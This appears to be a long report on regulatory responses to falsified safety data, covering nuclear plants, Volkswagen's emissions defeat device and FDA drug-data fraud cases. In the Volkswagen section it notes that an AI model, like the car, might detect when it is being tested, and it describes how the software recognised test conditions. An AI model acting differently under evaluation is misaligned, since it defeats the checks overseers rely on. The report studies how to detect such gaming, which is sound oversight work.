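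An outside committee of lawyers finished its investigation in September. It found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 cases, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The committee could not decide about the other 17 because there were too few records, according to a later Xinhua report, Zhang's *Earthquake Data Fraud at Japanese Nuclear Plant Rated "Most Serious"* (2026).

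The committee concluded that staff felt pressured by senior management because the restart was behind schedule. Whistleblowers had raised concerns in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed these concerns, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Interviewing these people during the review could have exposed the manipulation years before the outside tip did.

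### After the withdrawal

On 14 September 2026, Chubu said it would withdraw both restart applications and that its president and chairman would resign. In late October, *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026) reported that the company would record a special loss of 380 billion yen.

The industry ministry ordered Chubu on 6 November to improve its operations and submit a plan to prevent a repeat, according to The Straits Times' *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations*. Chubu submitted the plan on 26 November. In it, the company promised to reform its culture and strengthen compliance and internal whistleblowing, according to CNA's *Chubu Electric penalises 13 people over Hamaoka seismic data misconduct*. The company asked two employees to resign and the former chairman to return half of six months' pay.

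The plan traced several scandals to a habit of keeping to existing plans when somebody found an error, according to Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric Disciplines Seven Former Executives*. In one of the other scandals, workers dismantling Hamaoka's two oldest reactors altered a subcontractor's records of the removed equipment, including its weight. *Chubu Electric Finds Improper Billing in N-Reactor Decommissioning* reports that some employees said they had wanted the records to match the work plan. An inspector can check a recorded weight by weighing the equipment, if it is still there, or by obtaining the subcontractor's original record.

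Changing a company's culture takes years and is hard to verify. In March, Chubu proposed a new quality assurance unit that would report to the head of the nuclear division. The unit would be independent of the earthquake team, but not of the division trying to restart the reactors. A requirement to give the regulator every simulated wave would be easier to check and would not depend on anyone's attitude.

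On 1 December, Japanese media quoted unnamed sources as saying that the NRA's staff had placed the violation in the most serious of four categories. They expected the authorities to penalise Chubu by the end of the year.

The safety question is still open. Chubu said in its March report that it had not determined what figure an honest selection would have given. No restart decision now depends on that figure, because of the withdrawal, but it still matters because spent nuclear fuel remains at the plant and Chubu could apply again.

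Tatsumi asked the NRA in parliament on 24 November to run its own analyses as a cross-check, so that other companies could not do the same thing. The NRA declined, according to Shimbun Akahata's *Regulator Should Run Its Own Analysis* (2026). Repeating a few simulations with new random numbers would take little work. It would show whether a supposedly average wave was actually average, even if it could not establish the correct ground motion.

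The same check would be useful at other plants. In January the NRA planned to urge other power companies to prepare proper documents for its reviews. That is a weak response to a method designed to make documents look proper. The NRA would have learned much more by comparing a sample of their submissions with their contractors' original reports.

### The altered rock descriptions at Tsuruga

The NRA had already dealt with altered records at Tsuruga, on the Sea of Japan coast. Japan Atomic Power Company applied in 2015 to restart the plant's second reactor. The main question was whether an active fault ran under the reactor, because Japanese rules prohibit important reactor buildings above one.

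The company's geologists had described cylinders of rock drilled from the ground. In February 2020, the NRA found that some descriptions differed from those in earlier submissions. In places, the company had changed "unconsolidated" to "consolidated". The distinction matters because soft, crushed rock in a fault can indicate relatively recent movement. The company said it had replaced observations made by eye with later microscope results.

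The microscope results may well have been better, but the company should have added them to the original observations, with a date and an explanation, so that reviewers could judge both. Instead, it overwrote the earlier description and removed the evidence that its geologists had seen something less favourable.

The NRA paused the review in August 2021 and inspected how the company handled its data. The review resumed in December 2022, but more errors appeared, and in April 2023 the NRA told the company to correct its application. The company submitted a new version that August, and NRA officials visited the site in June 2024 to examine the ground themselves. In November 2024 the NRA refused permission because it could not rule out that a fault found about 300 metres north of the reactor building was active and ran beneath the building. This was its first refusal under the standards that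 Japan adopted after Fukushima.

At Tsuruga, the altered descriptions delayed the decision, but the NRA still answered the safety question and based its refusal on the geology. It could do so because it still had the earlier documents to compare with the new ones, and because people could examine the rock again. At Hamaoka, some of the rejected waves may no longer exist, and Chubu withdrew before anyone had answered the safety question.

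### The car that recognised its test

Deception can be harder to detect in a product controlled by software than in false records like those at Hamaoka and Tsuruga, which do not change when an inspector reads them. The software may make the product behave properly only during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that did this in the United States from the 2009 model year.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies car models based largely on tests that the makers run themselves. In the laboratory, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a schedule of speeds published in advance, and instruments measure the exhaust. The makers must also disclose any device that makes the pollution controls less effective in some conditions. The law bans such a device if it does so in normal driving without a valid reason, such as protecting the engine from damage.

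Volkswagen did not disclose that its cars' software could detect an official emissions test. The EPA explained in its notice of violation of 18 September 2015 that the software monitored steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If these matched the test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. Otherwise it reduced their effect, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. The notice covered about 482,000 cars.

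The EPA could not use the official test to tell a clean car from one rigged to pass it, because both would pass however many times the agency repeated the test. At Diablo Canyon, by contrast, a larger sample would have been more likely to include an error.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars, two Volkswagens and a BMW, in ordinary driving. In 2013 the engineers attached portable instruments to the exhausts and drove around Californian cities, in the hills and on motorways. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed when California's air regulator tested them on rollers.

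The road tests did not prove that Volkswagen was cheating, because hills, cold weather and heavy traffic can all increase emissions. Even the BMW exceeded the limit on some steep roads. For more than a year, Volkswagen used this uncertainty to blame technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update that it said would fix the problem.

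California's regulator then tested updated cars on the road and in the laboratory, where it also changed the official test by running one part of the schedule repeatedly. Emissions rose as the laboratory test continued, and weather and hills could not be the cause because the car was on rollers. By changing one condition at a time, the engineers ruled out most of the excuses Volkswagen could have made.

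The EPA and California also refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results. Volkswagen could not sell the new cars without approval, so it had a strong reason to answer. On 3 September 2015 it admitted that its cars contained a defeat device.

### Testing without warning

On 25 September 2015, a week after the notice of violation, the EPA wrote to all car makers that it would add tests to its normal programme. It could use any driving pattern or conditions that a car might reasonably meet in ordinary use, and it would not tell the makers which ones it had chosen. It already had the legal power to do this. The tests applied to every maker, including those not under suspicion, because the official test had missed Volkswagen's cheating.

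In January 2017, about 16 months after the expanded testing began, the EPA accused another company, Fiat Chrysler, of failing to disclose software in about 104,000 diesel vehicles. The agency said the tests had revealed higher emissions in normal driving. Fiat Chrysler denied setting out to cheat and settled the civil case in 2019 without admitting wrongdoing. Its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy in 2022.

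Unannounced testing can be fair to makers, who need to know what their products must achieve. A regulator can publish the limits and the range of conditions in which they apply while keeping the particular route or schedule secret. A maker that designs for the whole range is unlikely to fail a surprise test within it.

The test also has to be hard for the maker to predict and for the product to detect. If a regulator always measures emissions on the same secret road, a maker may eventually learn where it is and program its cars to recognise it. The instruments might also reveal the test, for instance by adding weight to the back of the car. The regulator should therefore vary the conditions, choose them after the maker has finished the product, and test some products obtained from ordinary customers. It can also use roadside sensors to measure the exhaust of passing cars without attaching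 anything to them.

A product that can detect when it is being tested, whether it is a car or an AI model, needs testing in conditions it cannot predict. Even then, the tests cover only the conditions that someone tries. When the results look wrong, investigators have to find out why. At Volkswagen the cause was in the software, and the EPA could have found it sooner by obtaining the original code and asking the engineers who wrote it what each part did.

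## Auditing what the developer said before

A road test can show that one car breaks the emissions limit, but the authority still has to decide how far to trust the maker's other statements. The FDA has a written procedure for this, the Application Integrity Policy. When reviewers learn that a firm has submitted false data, they stop work on every application it might affect. They resume only after auditors have reviewed the firm's earlier submissions.

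### The generic drug scandal

In July 1988, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives began investigating generic drug makers. By 1991, investigators had found that four FDA employees had accepted illegal payments from generic drug companies and that 11 companies had falsified data in their applications. Because fraud in one application had so often meant fraud in others, FDA decided that checking only the applications where it already had evidence of fraud would be inadequate.

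FDA published its policy in September 1991. The policy is an instruction to FDA's managers and places no legal duty on companies, so a firm can refuse to audit its data. But FDA will not approve a drug while it has serious doubts about the data, so a firm that wants new approvals has a strong reason to cooperate. A firm that only wants to keep selling approved drugs has less reason, because FDA would have to use separate legal procedures to withdraw those approvals.

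### From suspicion to reinstatement

Under FDA's *Application Integrity Policy*, a set of staff procedures from 1998, an employee who notices a suspicious submission should report it and not assume it is an isolated case. Inspectors then visit the firm to find out how far the problem extends. Before invoking the policy, FDA generally needs evidence of a pattern or practice of wrongful acts, whether careless or dishonest.

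The head of the FDA centre responsible for the product then writes to the firm, and reviewers stop studying the science in the affected applications. FDA calls this deferral of review. Reviewers may carry on to a logical stopping point, but they may not tell the firm about any deficiencies they find. Before resuming scientific review, FDA carries out a validity assessment, which combines its own inspection of the firm with a check of the firm's internal audit. This order makes sense because analysing invented results would be wasted work.

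The firm should hire outside consultants to look for every wrongful act connected with its applications, and for differences between how it told FDA it would make a drug and how it actually did. FDA recommends that the firm send the agency the audit plan for comment before the audit starts. The consultants should send their reports to FDA and the firm at the same time, so that managers cannot edit them first.

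Next, the firm writes a corrective action operating plan covering areas such as training, data controls and discipline. The firm must remove anyone who may have been involved from authority over FDA-regulated matters, though it need not dismiss them. Its chief executive or another senior official commits to the plan in writing. One commenter objected in 1991 that no executive could guarantee there would be no more fraud. FDA replied that it wanted a commitment to reasonable controls, not a guarantee.

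If an application contains fraudulent data, FDA ordinarily refuses or withdraws approval, even if the firm offers to replace the false data with valid data. The firm has to submit a new application that identifies the false parts of the old one. If a firm could simply replace the data whenever FDA noticed a problem, it would lose little by submitting false data first. FDA may let a firm correct innocent errors by amending the application.

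Finally, inspectors return to check that the firm has completed the audit and carried out the plan. FDA should not lift the policy for only some of the affected applications, but it can make exceptions for individual drugs, for example when the firm is the only supplier.

### How far the doubt spreads

The scope of the freeze depends mainly on what caused the false data. If the problem seems confined to one application, FDA's staff normally refuse that application in the ordinary review. But they can invoke the policy over a single application if the cause could affect anything the firm submits, for example because the firm has no system for checking its submissions, or because its staff are untrained, repeatedly ignore procedures or cannot be relied on to tell the truth.

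When the false data come from one factory or laboratory, the freeze can cover every application that uses data from that site, including applications for drugs made elsewhere. If the firm's problems extend beyond one site, the freeze can cover everything the firm has filed. If an outside contractor supplied the false data, FDA considers whether the applicant knew or should have known they were false, and whether the contractor supplied data for other applications.

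Several companies wanted FDA to freeze only applications directly connected to the wrongful act. One argued that fraud in a generic drug application should not lead FDA to check the firm's applications for new drugs. FDA disagreed, partly because it had recently found untrue statements in applications for innovative animal drugs. A direct connection would also be hard to establish at the start, because the audit reveals which applications are connected.

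### Ranbaxy's stability tests

FDA used the policy against one site of Ranbaxy Laboratories, an Indian company that was among the largest foreign suppliers of generic drugs to the United States. Many of the false data concerned stability tests, which show whether a medicine keeps its strength and purity until its expiry date. The maker stores samples in a chamber at a set temperature and humidity and tests some after, for example, three, six, nine and 12 months.

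In February 2006, inspectors at Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant in northern India found hundreds of these samples in refrigerators. Staff had taken them out of the chambers and refrigerated them until testing. The logbooks did not identify the refrigerated samples or show how long they had been there. In a letter to the company's chief executive, FDA (2009) said it had since learned that Ranbaxy itself had counted 239 refrigerated samples connected with American applications. The company estimated that 67 samples on a later list had been refrigerated for between two and 201 days.

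Ranbaxy told FDA that it stored the samples at room temperature or in harsher conditions, and did not mention refrigerators. It also reported false test dates. Staff did some tests months later than the company said, and often did the three-, six- and nine-month tests within days of each other. Refrigeration slows most chemical breakdown, so a sample moved from the chamber to a refrigerator at three months might still have given roughly the right three-month result when tested late. But if the dates had been accurate, a reviewer could have asked where the samples were kept until they were tested.

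Ranbaxy's corrections were unreliable too. In August 2006 it gave FDA the true test dates for two drugs, but kept using the false ones in its annual reports. In July 2007, the company's lawyer sent FDA the results of a recheck by Ranbaxy and a consultant. All 171 reports on one group of refrigerated samples had wrong dates, and the recheck found 122 instances where reported test values did not match the raw data. A separate audit of 15 approved applications found 1,676 errors.

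Ranbaxy sent FDA two sets of corrected reports about the same batches of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. One set said that samples had spent up to 116 days in a refrigerator, while the other did not mention refrigeration. Some of the test dates and results also differed. Three employees had prepared, checked and approved each set.

Many of these errors may have been harmless, and Ranbaxy reported that all the refrigerated samples it rechecked had met their specifications. But in another application, the company had first reported a passing result for an impurity that exceeded its limit. It told FDA that its corrections did not affect its conclusions about the drug's stability, and in the same document it withdrew the type of packaging involved.

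In March 2008, inspectors visited Batamandi, a unit Ranbaxy had registered separately from Paonta Sahib. They found manufacturing records with the signatures or initials of employees who had not been in the building on the dates shown. Some of those employees had supposedly verified manufacturing steps, so the records were not evidence that anyone had checked the work. FDA treated Batamandi as part of Paonta Sahib because the older site had taken part in its production and testing. Otherwise, a firm could limit the scope of a freeze by registering a new building under another name.

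### The freeze at Paonta Sahib

FDA first received information about possible fraud at Ranbaxy in August 2005. It sent the company a warning letter in June 2006, and in September 2008 it stopped imports of more than 30 drugs from the Paonta Sahib and Dewas plants. It invoked the Application Integrity Policy only on 25 February 2009, three and a half years after the tip.

The freeze covered any application that contained data from Paonta Sahib. According to a news release from FDA (2009), this included some drugs that Ranbaxy made in the United States. The freeze did not cover data from Dewas or the company's other plants.

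This scope matched the evidence in FDA's letter, which all concerned Paonta Sahib, but it was probably too narrow. A court settlement three years later extended the audit to Dewas. According to FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*, the agency then used the settlement to stop production for the American market at two more Ranbaxy plants, Mohali in September 2013 and Toansa in January 2014. FDA could issue these orders for poor manufacturing as well as false data, so they do not prove that the company had falsified data at either plant, but they do suggest that its problems were not limited to one site.

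### The consent decree

The government filed the settlement in January 2012 as a consent decree, which a court can enforce. Ranbaxy neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2012) turned much of FDA's voluntary policy into legal obligations with deadlines.

Ranbaxy had to hire a "Data Integrity Expert" with no other financial ties to the company. The expert first identified when the wrongful acts had occurred, then interviewed people who had worked at the plants around that time, including former employees where possible. The expert then collected documents to check whether they supported what people had said. Using interviews to decide what to look for is sensible, because staff at Hamaoka described far more cases of manipulation than the documents showed. The expert also had to find out which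 managers had been in charge, whether they could still influence data, and whether other plants were involved.

The expert then had to audit every application that had ever contained data from Paonta Sahib or Dewas, even if Ranbaxy had since replaced the data. If the audit found an untrue statement, Ranbaxy generally had to withdraw the application, unless the false data came from Paonta Sahib and the company had replaced them before FDA announced the freeze. Any application not audited within four years would lapse, so Ranbaxy could not gain by delaying.

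Ranbaxy could also avoid an audit by withdrawing an application within 90 days, provided it never applied for the same drug again. By August 2012, FDA had withdrawn 27 generic drug applications at the company's request (Gaffney, 2012, *Citing Consent Decree, Ranbaxy Withdraws Dozens of Generic Drug Registrations*). Withdrawal saved auditors' time and removed doubtful drugs quickly. However, a company may most want to withdraw the applications with the most false data, and auditing them could show who was responsible and where else they had worked.

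To prevent new false statements, Ranbaxy had to set up an Office of Data Reliability in the United States. The office would audit every application from the company's sites before submission, and its head could block an application. Every employee who had produced or processed data for an application had to certify their part. Outside auditors would keep inspecting the data at Paonta Sahib and Dewas for at least five years after FDA was satisfied.

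The decree had different rules for reinstatement at the two plants. At Dewas, FDA could clear each application once the expert had audited it. At Paonta Sahib, which was under the Application Integrity Policy, FDA would resume review only when Ranbaxy had met the requirements for all the affected applications. The Paonta Sahib rule put more pressure on the company to correct everything, but one difficult audit could delay a drug with sound data. The Dewas rule seems better when auditors already know what caused the false data and can tell which applications it affected.

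Ranbaxy also gave up any claim to 180 days of exclusive sales for three drugs, a valuable privilege that American law gives to some generic companies that apply first. It would pay up to $3 million for each new untrue statement in an application, and at most $30 million a year, according to PharmTech's *FDA Files Consent Decree Against Ranbaxy* (2012). At the maximum rate, the company would reach the yearly limit after ten untrue statements and owe nothing more under that clause for any others that year. FDA's letter had listed thousands of errors, though not all of them would count as untrue statements.

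### The guilty plea and the site's status today

In May 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, including four for knowingly making material false statements to the FDA (The Pharma Letter, *US DoJ says Ranbaxy pleads guilty and agrees to pay $500 million*). The company paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy director who exposed the violations, was entitled to $48.6 million as a whistleblower, according to Business Standard.

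Sun Pharmaceutical Industries completed its merger with Ranbaxy in March 2015. Paonta Sahib was still on FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* in August 2026, more than 17 years after the freeze began. The list's revision history gives start and end dates for four other firms, which spent about 18 months, three and a half years, five years and ten years on the list. FDA believes five of the 11 firms still listed are out of business.

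Deferral formally leaves approval possible, but a 17-year delay is hard to distinguish from a refusal. The firm may be partly responsible for the delay, since it can decide that a site's applications are not worth the cost of an audit. FDA has not added anyone to the list since October 2011. It has continued to find false data, including at contract laboratories, but has handled those cases in other ways.

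### What happened to patients

FDA reported no evidence that Ranbaxy's drugs had harmed anyone. In the *Transcript of Media Briefing on Ranbaxy Labs* (2008), FDA officials said the agency had tested many products from Paonta Sahib and Dewas in 2006, and all had met their specifications. They had also reviewed reports of side effects and found no sign of harm. In February 2009, FDA repeated that it had not identified any health risk and advised patients to keep taking their medicine.

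A reporter at the 2008 briefing pointed out that reports of side effects would probably not reveal a drug that was too weak. Suppose an antibiotic cures 90% of patients at full strength and 85% after losing some potency. A doctor who treats 20 patients would on average see three failures instead of two, and would have little reason to blame the pills. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, called it a good question and said this was why the agency had measured how much drug the pills contained. His colleague Deborah Autor did not have the number of samples at hand.

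The tests were better evidence than the side-effect reports, but they showed only how strong a pill was on the day it was tested, and the false data concerned how strong it would be months later. FDA could have reduced this uncertainty by buying pills close to their expiry date from pharmacies and testing those.

The guilty plea also does not show whether patients received defective drugs. IndustryWeek's *US Fines Indian Drug Giant Ranbaxy $500 Million* reported that Ranbaxy had sent the United States adulterated batches of an acne drug, an epilepsy drug and an antibiotic. But American law counts a drug as adulterated if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if the pills themselves are sound. In the civil case, the government also alleged that some drugs had not met their specifications. The evidence suggests that most patients received adequate medicine, but it cannot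 rule out that some received weak or impure pills without anyone noticing.

### Approved drugs and shortages

The policy is least effective for drugs people are already taking. Deferral stops FDA from approving new products, but it does not remove approved ones from pharmacies, even if their approval relied on data from the same laboratory. The import ban had already stopped most new shipments from Paonta Sahib, but FDA did not recall the stock that had arrived before it.

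FDA's reasons were that it had no evidence of defective pills and that patients could endanger themselves by stopping treatment. Those are good reasons for not withdrawing drugs immediately, but weaker ones for leaving a drug on sale for years, because an approved drug with false data exposes more people than one still awaiting approval. The 1991 policy allows FDA to ask for new tests of marketed drugs, especially those that are hard to make or whose effects depend on small changes in dose. Such tests should have a deadline, as the audits in the Ranbaxy decree did.

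Removing a drug can also cause a shortage. Before the 2008 import ban, FDA checked whether other manufacturers could replace Ranbaxy's products and concluded that they could for all but one, an antiviral capsule called acyclovir that only Ranbaxy supplied to the United States. FDA exempted the capsules from the ban and said it would ask the company to show that it had made each batch under proper control. This let FDA rely on evidence about each batch instead of trusting the company, but it is practical only for a few products.

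FDA's assessment covered only the United States, but some of the affected drugs were for an American programme that supplies AIDS medicine abroad. FDA told the World Health Organization and the programme's officials about its concerns, and left them to decide what to do.

### An audit at the firm's expense

FDA wants firms to pay for an outside audit because it has too few staff to review every file itself. One commenter warned in 1991 that a consultant had already failed to uncover false statements in some generic drug applications. FDA replied that it would use a firm's audit to supplement its own investigation and would check a consultant's findings before accepting them.

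Ranbaxy admitted that consultants it had hired to audit its manufacturing identified deviations in 2003 and 2005, including in stability testing, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). Yet FDA did not learn about the refrigerators until its own inspection in 2006. The rule that consultants must report to FDA and the firm at the same time would have prevented this delay, but it applies only once FDA has invoked the policy. Whether auditors can be independent of the company that pays them is a separate problem.

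### One laboratory and more than 400 medicines

Many generic drug companies pay contract laboratories to do the main study their applications require, called a bioequivalence study. Volunteers take the generic and the brand-name drug at different times, and the laboratory measures how much of each reaches their blood. If the results are similar enough, regulators accept that the generic will work like the original. A laboratory that falsifies these results can put many firms' drugs in doubt at once.

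Spain's medicines agency inspected Synapse Labs, a company in Pune, India, and reported its findings to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which began a review in July 2023. EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024) cites irregularities in the study data and inadequate documentation and computer systems. *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs* reported that the review covered more than 400 medicines that Synapse had tested for companies in the European Union. Some had enough other evidence of bioequivalence to stay on sale. EMA recommended suspending the marketing authorizations for many of the rest, and in May 2024 the European Commission asked member states to do so.

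The drugs were suspended because EMA wanted data from a more reliable source, although it had found no evidence that they were harmful or ineffective. If a medicine was critical in a country, the national authority could keep it available while its maker produced new data.

FDA wrote to Synapse in February 2024 about anomalies in its studies. Synapse responded, and FDA replied that the laboratory had given no scientifically valid reason to trust the rest of its data when some studies contained evidence of falsification. The agency rejected all of Synapse's study data. Drug companies that had relied on Synapse for essential studies had to repeat them elsewhere.

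Unlike the Europeans, FDA left the approved drugs on sale. It changed their rating to "BX", which means the evidence is not good enough to treat the generic as equivalent to the brand-name drug. Pharmacists generally cannot substitute a drug with this rating automatically, but doctors can still prescribe it. FDA had done the same in an earlier case involving two other contract laboratories, downgrading more than 100 applications, according to Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data*.

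MedShadow's *Hundreds Of Drugs Remain On The Market After Fraudulent Trials* criticised the FDA's approach. To find out whether a medicine was affected, a patient would have to look up its manufacturer in an FDA database. When MedShadow searched for atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, it found nearly 187 entries, eight of them with the BX rating. With so many alternatives, suspending those eight would probably have caused little disruption. The European approach therefore seems better for common drugs, as long as regulators check supplies first and keep the exception for critical medicines.

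The companies that hired Synapse may not have known that its data were unreliable, but they still had to pay for new studies or risk losing their approvals. False blood test results are uninformative even if the company didn't know they were false, though the requirement can seem unfair. The cost also gives companies a reason to inspect laboratories before relying on them. The Ranbaxy decree did less to ensure such inspections, because it required the expert to check the contractors' data in Ranbaxy's files but not to visit the contractors.

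## Who does the rechecking and who decides it is finished

A developer whose assurance has proved untrue usually has to hire someone else to recheck its work. Ranbaxy paid its auditors, and PG&E paid the engineers who reviewed Diablo Canyon's earthquake design. The authority has to judge how far it can trust reviewers the developer is paying. Later it has to decide when they have checked enough, even though it was the one that accepted the original assurance.

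### What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer can be independent of the developer in some ways but not others. An engineer who helped to design a pipe support is a poor judge of whether the design was sound. Being paid by the developer, or hoping for further contracts, can also compromise a reviewer's judgment. Even a reviewer with no ties to the developer will find little if the developer chooses which calculations to hand over.

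A developer that sees the reviewer's drafts before the authority does can argue against a finding before anyone outside knows about it. If the reviewer reports only to the developer, the authority may never hear of the finding.

It is often hard to find reviewers who are both independent and expert. Lawyers could establish what Chubu's staff had done at Hamaoka, but judging whether a reactor's pipes will hold takes experienced engineers, and most of them work for firms that depend on the nuclear industry. Strict rules about past work and payment therefore leave fewer experts to choose from, whereas any competent firm can follow strict rules about scope, drafts and reporting. An authority that has to compromise should accept a reviewer's general ties to the industry but insist on the other rules.

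### The Cloud report

Soon after PG&E discovered the mirror-image error in September 1981, it asked Robert Cloud, who ran the engineering firm R. L. Cloud Associates, to look for other mistakes in the earthquake design. On 9 October, Cloud described his plan to the NRC as an independent assessment. Harold Denton, who headed the NRC's reactor licensing office, wanted an interim report before PG&E loaded any fuel.

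They met again on 3 November. By then people in Congress and other parties to the case were asking how independent Cloud was. According to *Additional Views of Commissioner Gilinsky* (Gilinsky, 1982), PG&E wanted the NRC to accept him early because that might have shortened the recheck. Denton asked whether the NRC would receive the same reports from Cloud that PG&E did. George Maneatis, a senior vice president, replied that the NRC had heard the findings almost as soon as he had. PG&E's lawyer, Bruce Norton, said the company did not have the report either, because Cloud had not finished it. He added that he resented the implication that Cloud was not independent.

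Cloud had given PG&E drafts on 21 and 26 October, and PG&E's staff had commented on both. A third draft was about to arrive. The NRC found out only because two members of Congress told it. Morris Udall told it that an earlier draft existed, and Leon Panetta told it about PG&E's comments.

NRC investigators then questioned 25 people under oath. Six of the PG&E employees at the meeting had known about the drafts, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Special Investigation* (1982). Four said they had not recognised the statements as misleading. The other two, including the engineer who administered Cloud's contract, had recognised this but did not tell a supervisor or the NRC. Norton and Maneatis said they had not learned about the drafts until December.

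Some of PG&E's comments would have made the drafts less critical of the company. One employee said he had objected to a paragraph reporting that PG&E had given its equipment suppliers no design information. The next page explained that PG&E had done the relevant analysis itself and so had nothing to send, but a reader who saw only the earlier paragraph would have thought it very damaging. His reason for commenting was fair, but an authority still needs to see such comments, because a company could use the same argument to soften a finding that deserved to look damaging.

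PG&E and the NRC had given Cloud little guidance about who should see his findings first, so he followed his usual practice and sent drafts to his client, PG&E. All five of his employees who worked on the drafts said PG&E had not pressured them to accept its comments. In a second phase, the investigators compared the drafts with the version PG&E had sent to the NRC and found that the records justified all but two of the changes.

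### Two divided votes

The five commissioners discussed the episode in private on 5 February 1982. They voted three to two that PG&E had made a material false statement, and three to two against a fine. Chilk recorded that Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford wanted to find a violation and impose a fine, while John Ahearne and Thomas Roberts wanted to do neither. The chairman, Nunzio Palladino, decided both votes by supporting the finding of a violation but not a fine.

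The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Discussion of Phase I of the Diablo Canyon Report* (1982), a partly redacted transcript, contains much of the argument. Ahearne thought the Commission should punish a wrong statement only if it was deliberate or significant. He didn't think Norton had lied, and the drafts had not surprised him, because consultants normally write them. He said he would have thought differently if the second phase had found that PG&E's comments had distorted the report. Roberts agreed that the statement was false but did not consider it material. When Gilinsky reminded him of the North Anna ruling, Roberts replied that VEPCO had made its statements in a certified written application, and that he would not change his mind.

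Palladino answered that intent was irrelevant to whether a statement was false. This one was material because PG&E had made it while the NRC was asking about Cloud's independence, so it could have influenced the staff. Bradford was most troubled that nobody at PG&E had gone back to Norton and given him the chance to correct himself.

The majority was right because, under the North Anna test, a reasonable official judging Cloud's independence would have wanted the drafts and PG&E's comments. Ahearne's reliance on the second phase has the same weakness as PG&E's later defence of its silence about the Pullman audit. In both cases, the reassuring result came only after the NRC had learned what PG&E left out.

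PG&E contested the violation in a sworn letter from its general counsel, Furbush (1982). He argued that nobody had meant to mislead the NRC, and that Norton had offered to give the NRC Cloud's report before PG&E got it or at the same time. He also said that auditors of every kind check facts by showing drafts to the people they audit. In his view, two disputed changes out of several hundred proved that the comments had not biased the report.

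Furbush had a good point about auditors. Checking facts with the developer prevents mistakes, and the NRC should have said in October how it wanted Cloud to handle drafts. But this doesn't excuse PG&E's answer on 3 November. If showing drafts to a client was normal, the six employees who knew about them had little reason not to disclose it.

Gilinsky dismissed PG&E's distinction between drafts and the final report, because drafting determines what a report emphasises. He wanted the NRC to treat Cloud's work as PG&E's own and find someone else to audit the recheck. In March the NRC's staff also questioned Cloud's independence, but Furbush noted that their reasons were financial and unrelated to the drafts. With the NRC's approval, Teledyne Engineering Services replaced Cloud as manager of the programme. Cloud's firm continued to work under Teledyne, so the recheck could still draw on its knowledge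 of the plant.

### Choosing the reviewers at Millstone

The NRC set stricter rules 15 years later at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Waterford, Connecticut. By the end of March 1996 its operator, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, had shut down all three reactors. They did not match the documents on which the NRC had licensed them. Some instruments still contained plastic shipping plugs. By July the company had listed 1,187 discrepancies at the third reactor alone, and planned to correct 597 of them before restarting it.

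The company had its own programme for finding and fixing such problems, but also a long record of leaving known ones uncorrected. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore issued an order on 14 August 1996 requiring an outside team to check the programme's results at each reactor before restart. The NRC had to approve the team and its plan, and the team had to send its findings to the NRC and the company at the same time. The company consented to the order and gave up its right to a hearing.

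The company proposed Sargent & Lundy, an engineering firm, for Millstone's third reactor. Local people objected that the firm earned much of its income from the nuclear industry and that the company had chosen it and was paying it. In *Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3*, Callan (1998), the NRC's executive director, reported how the agency's staff had tried to deal with this. The staff acknowledged that they were balancing independence against skill. They checked that the firm and its pension and savings plans held no shares or bonds in the plant's owners, and interviewed every specialist about their finances and past work. The firm could not seek other work from the plant's parent company, Northeast Utilities, during the review or for a year afterwards. Final approval came in August 1997, more than seven months after the company proposed the firm.

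The NRC set the scope of the detailed review. It let a state body, the Connecticut Nuclear Energy Advisory Council, choose two of the groups of systems, which contained 11 systems in all. Sargent & Lundy and the company had to communicate mostly in writing. The NRC monitored everything except administrative matters, and the council could observe. The firm posted each discrepancy on a website two business days after reporting it, and later added the company's reply. If the firm and the company could not agree on a finding, the NRC decided.

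Callan admitted that these rules made exchanging technical information slow and inefficient, because the firm often had to write again to explain what it was asking. But the rules would have prevented the confusion over Cloud's drafts. A company could still dispute a finding, but only after the NRC had received it. The rules were probably worth the delay at a plant whose managers had so often failed to act on bad news.

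The outside team at Millstone also did more of the work than the one at Diablo Canyon. Denton gave the figures for Diablo Canyon's earthquake recheck at the meeting recorded in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Discussion/Possible Vote on Full Power Operating License for Diablo Canyon* (1984), and Callan gave those for Millstone.

| Who did the work | Diablo Canyon | Millstone's third reactor |
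|---|---|---|
| The company | About 1,500 person-years | About 700,000 hours |
| The outside reviewers | About 150 person-years | About 160,000 hours |
| The NRC | 15 person-years | About 12,000 hours of inspections |

Outside reviewers worked one hour for every ten the company worked at Diablo Canyon, and more than two for every ten at Millstone. The NRC did only a small share of the work at both plants, so it depended heavily on the outside reviewers.

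### Oversight of employee complaints

Millstone's workers had known about some of the problems, but many were reluctant to report them. The company's own studies since 1991 had found that managers tended to punish people who raised safety concerns. The NRC received an average of 42 complaints a year about the site, which suggested that employees did not trust the company to deal with them.

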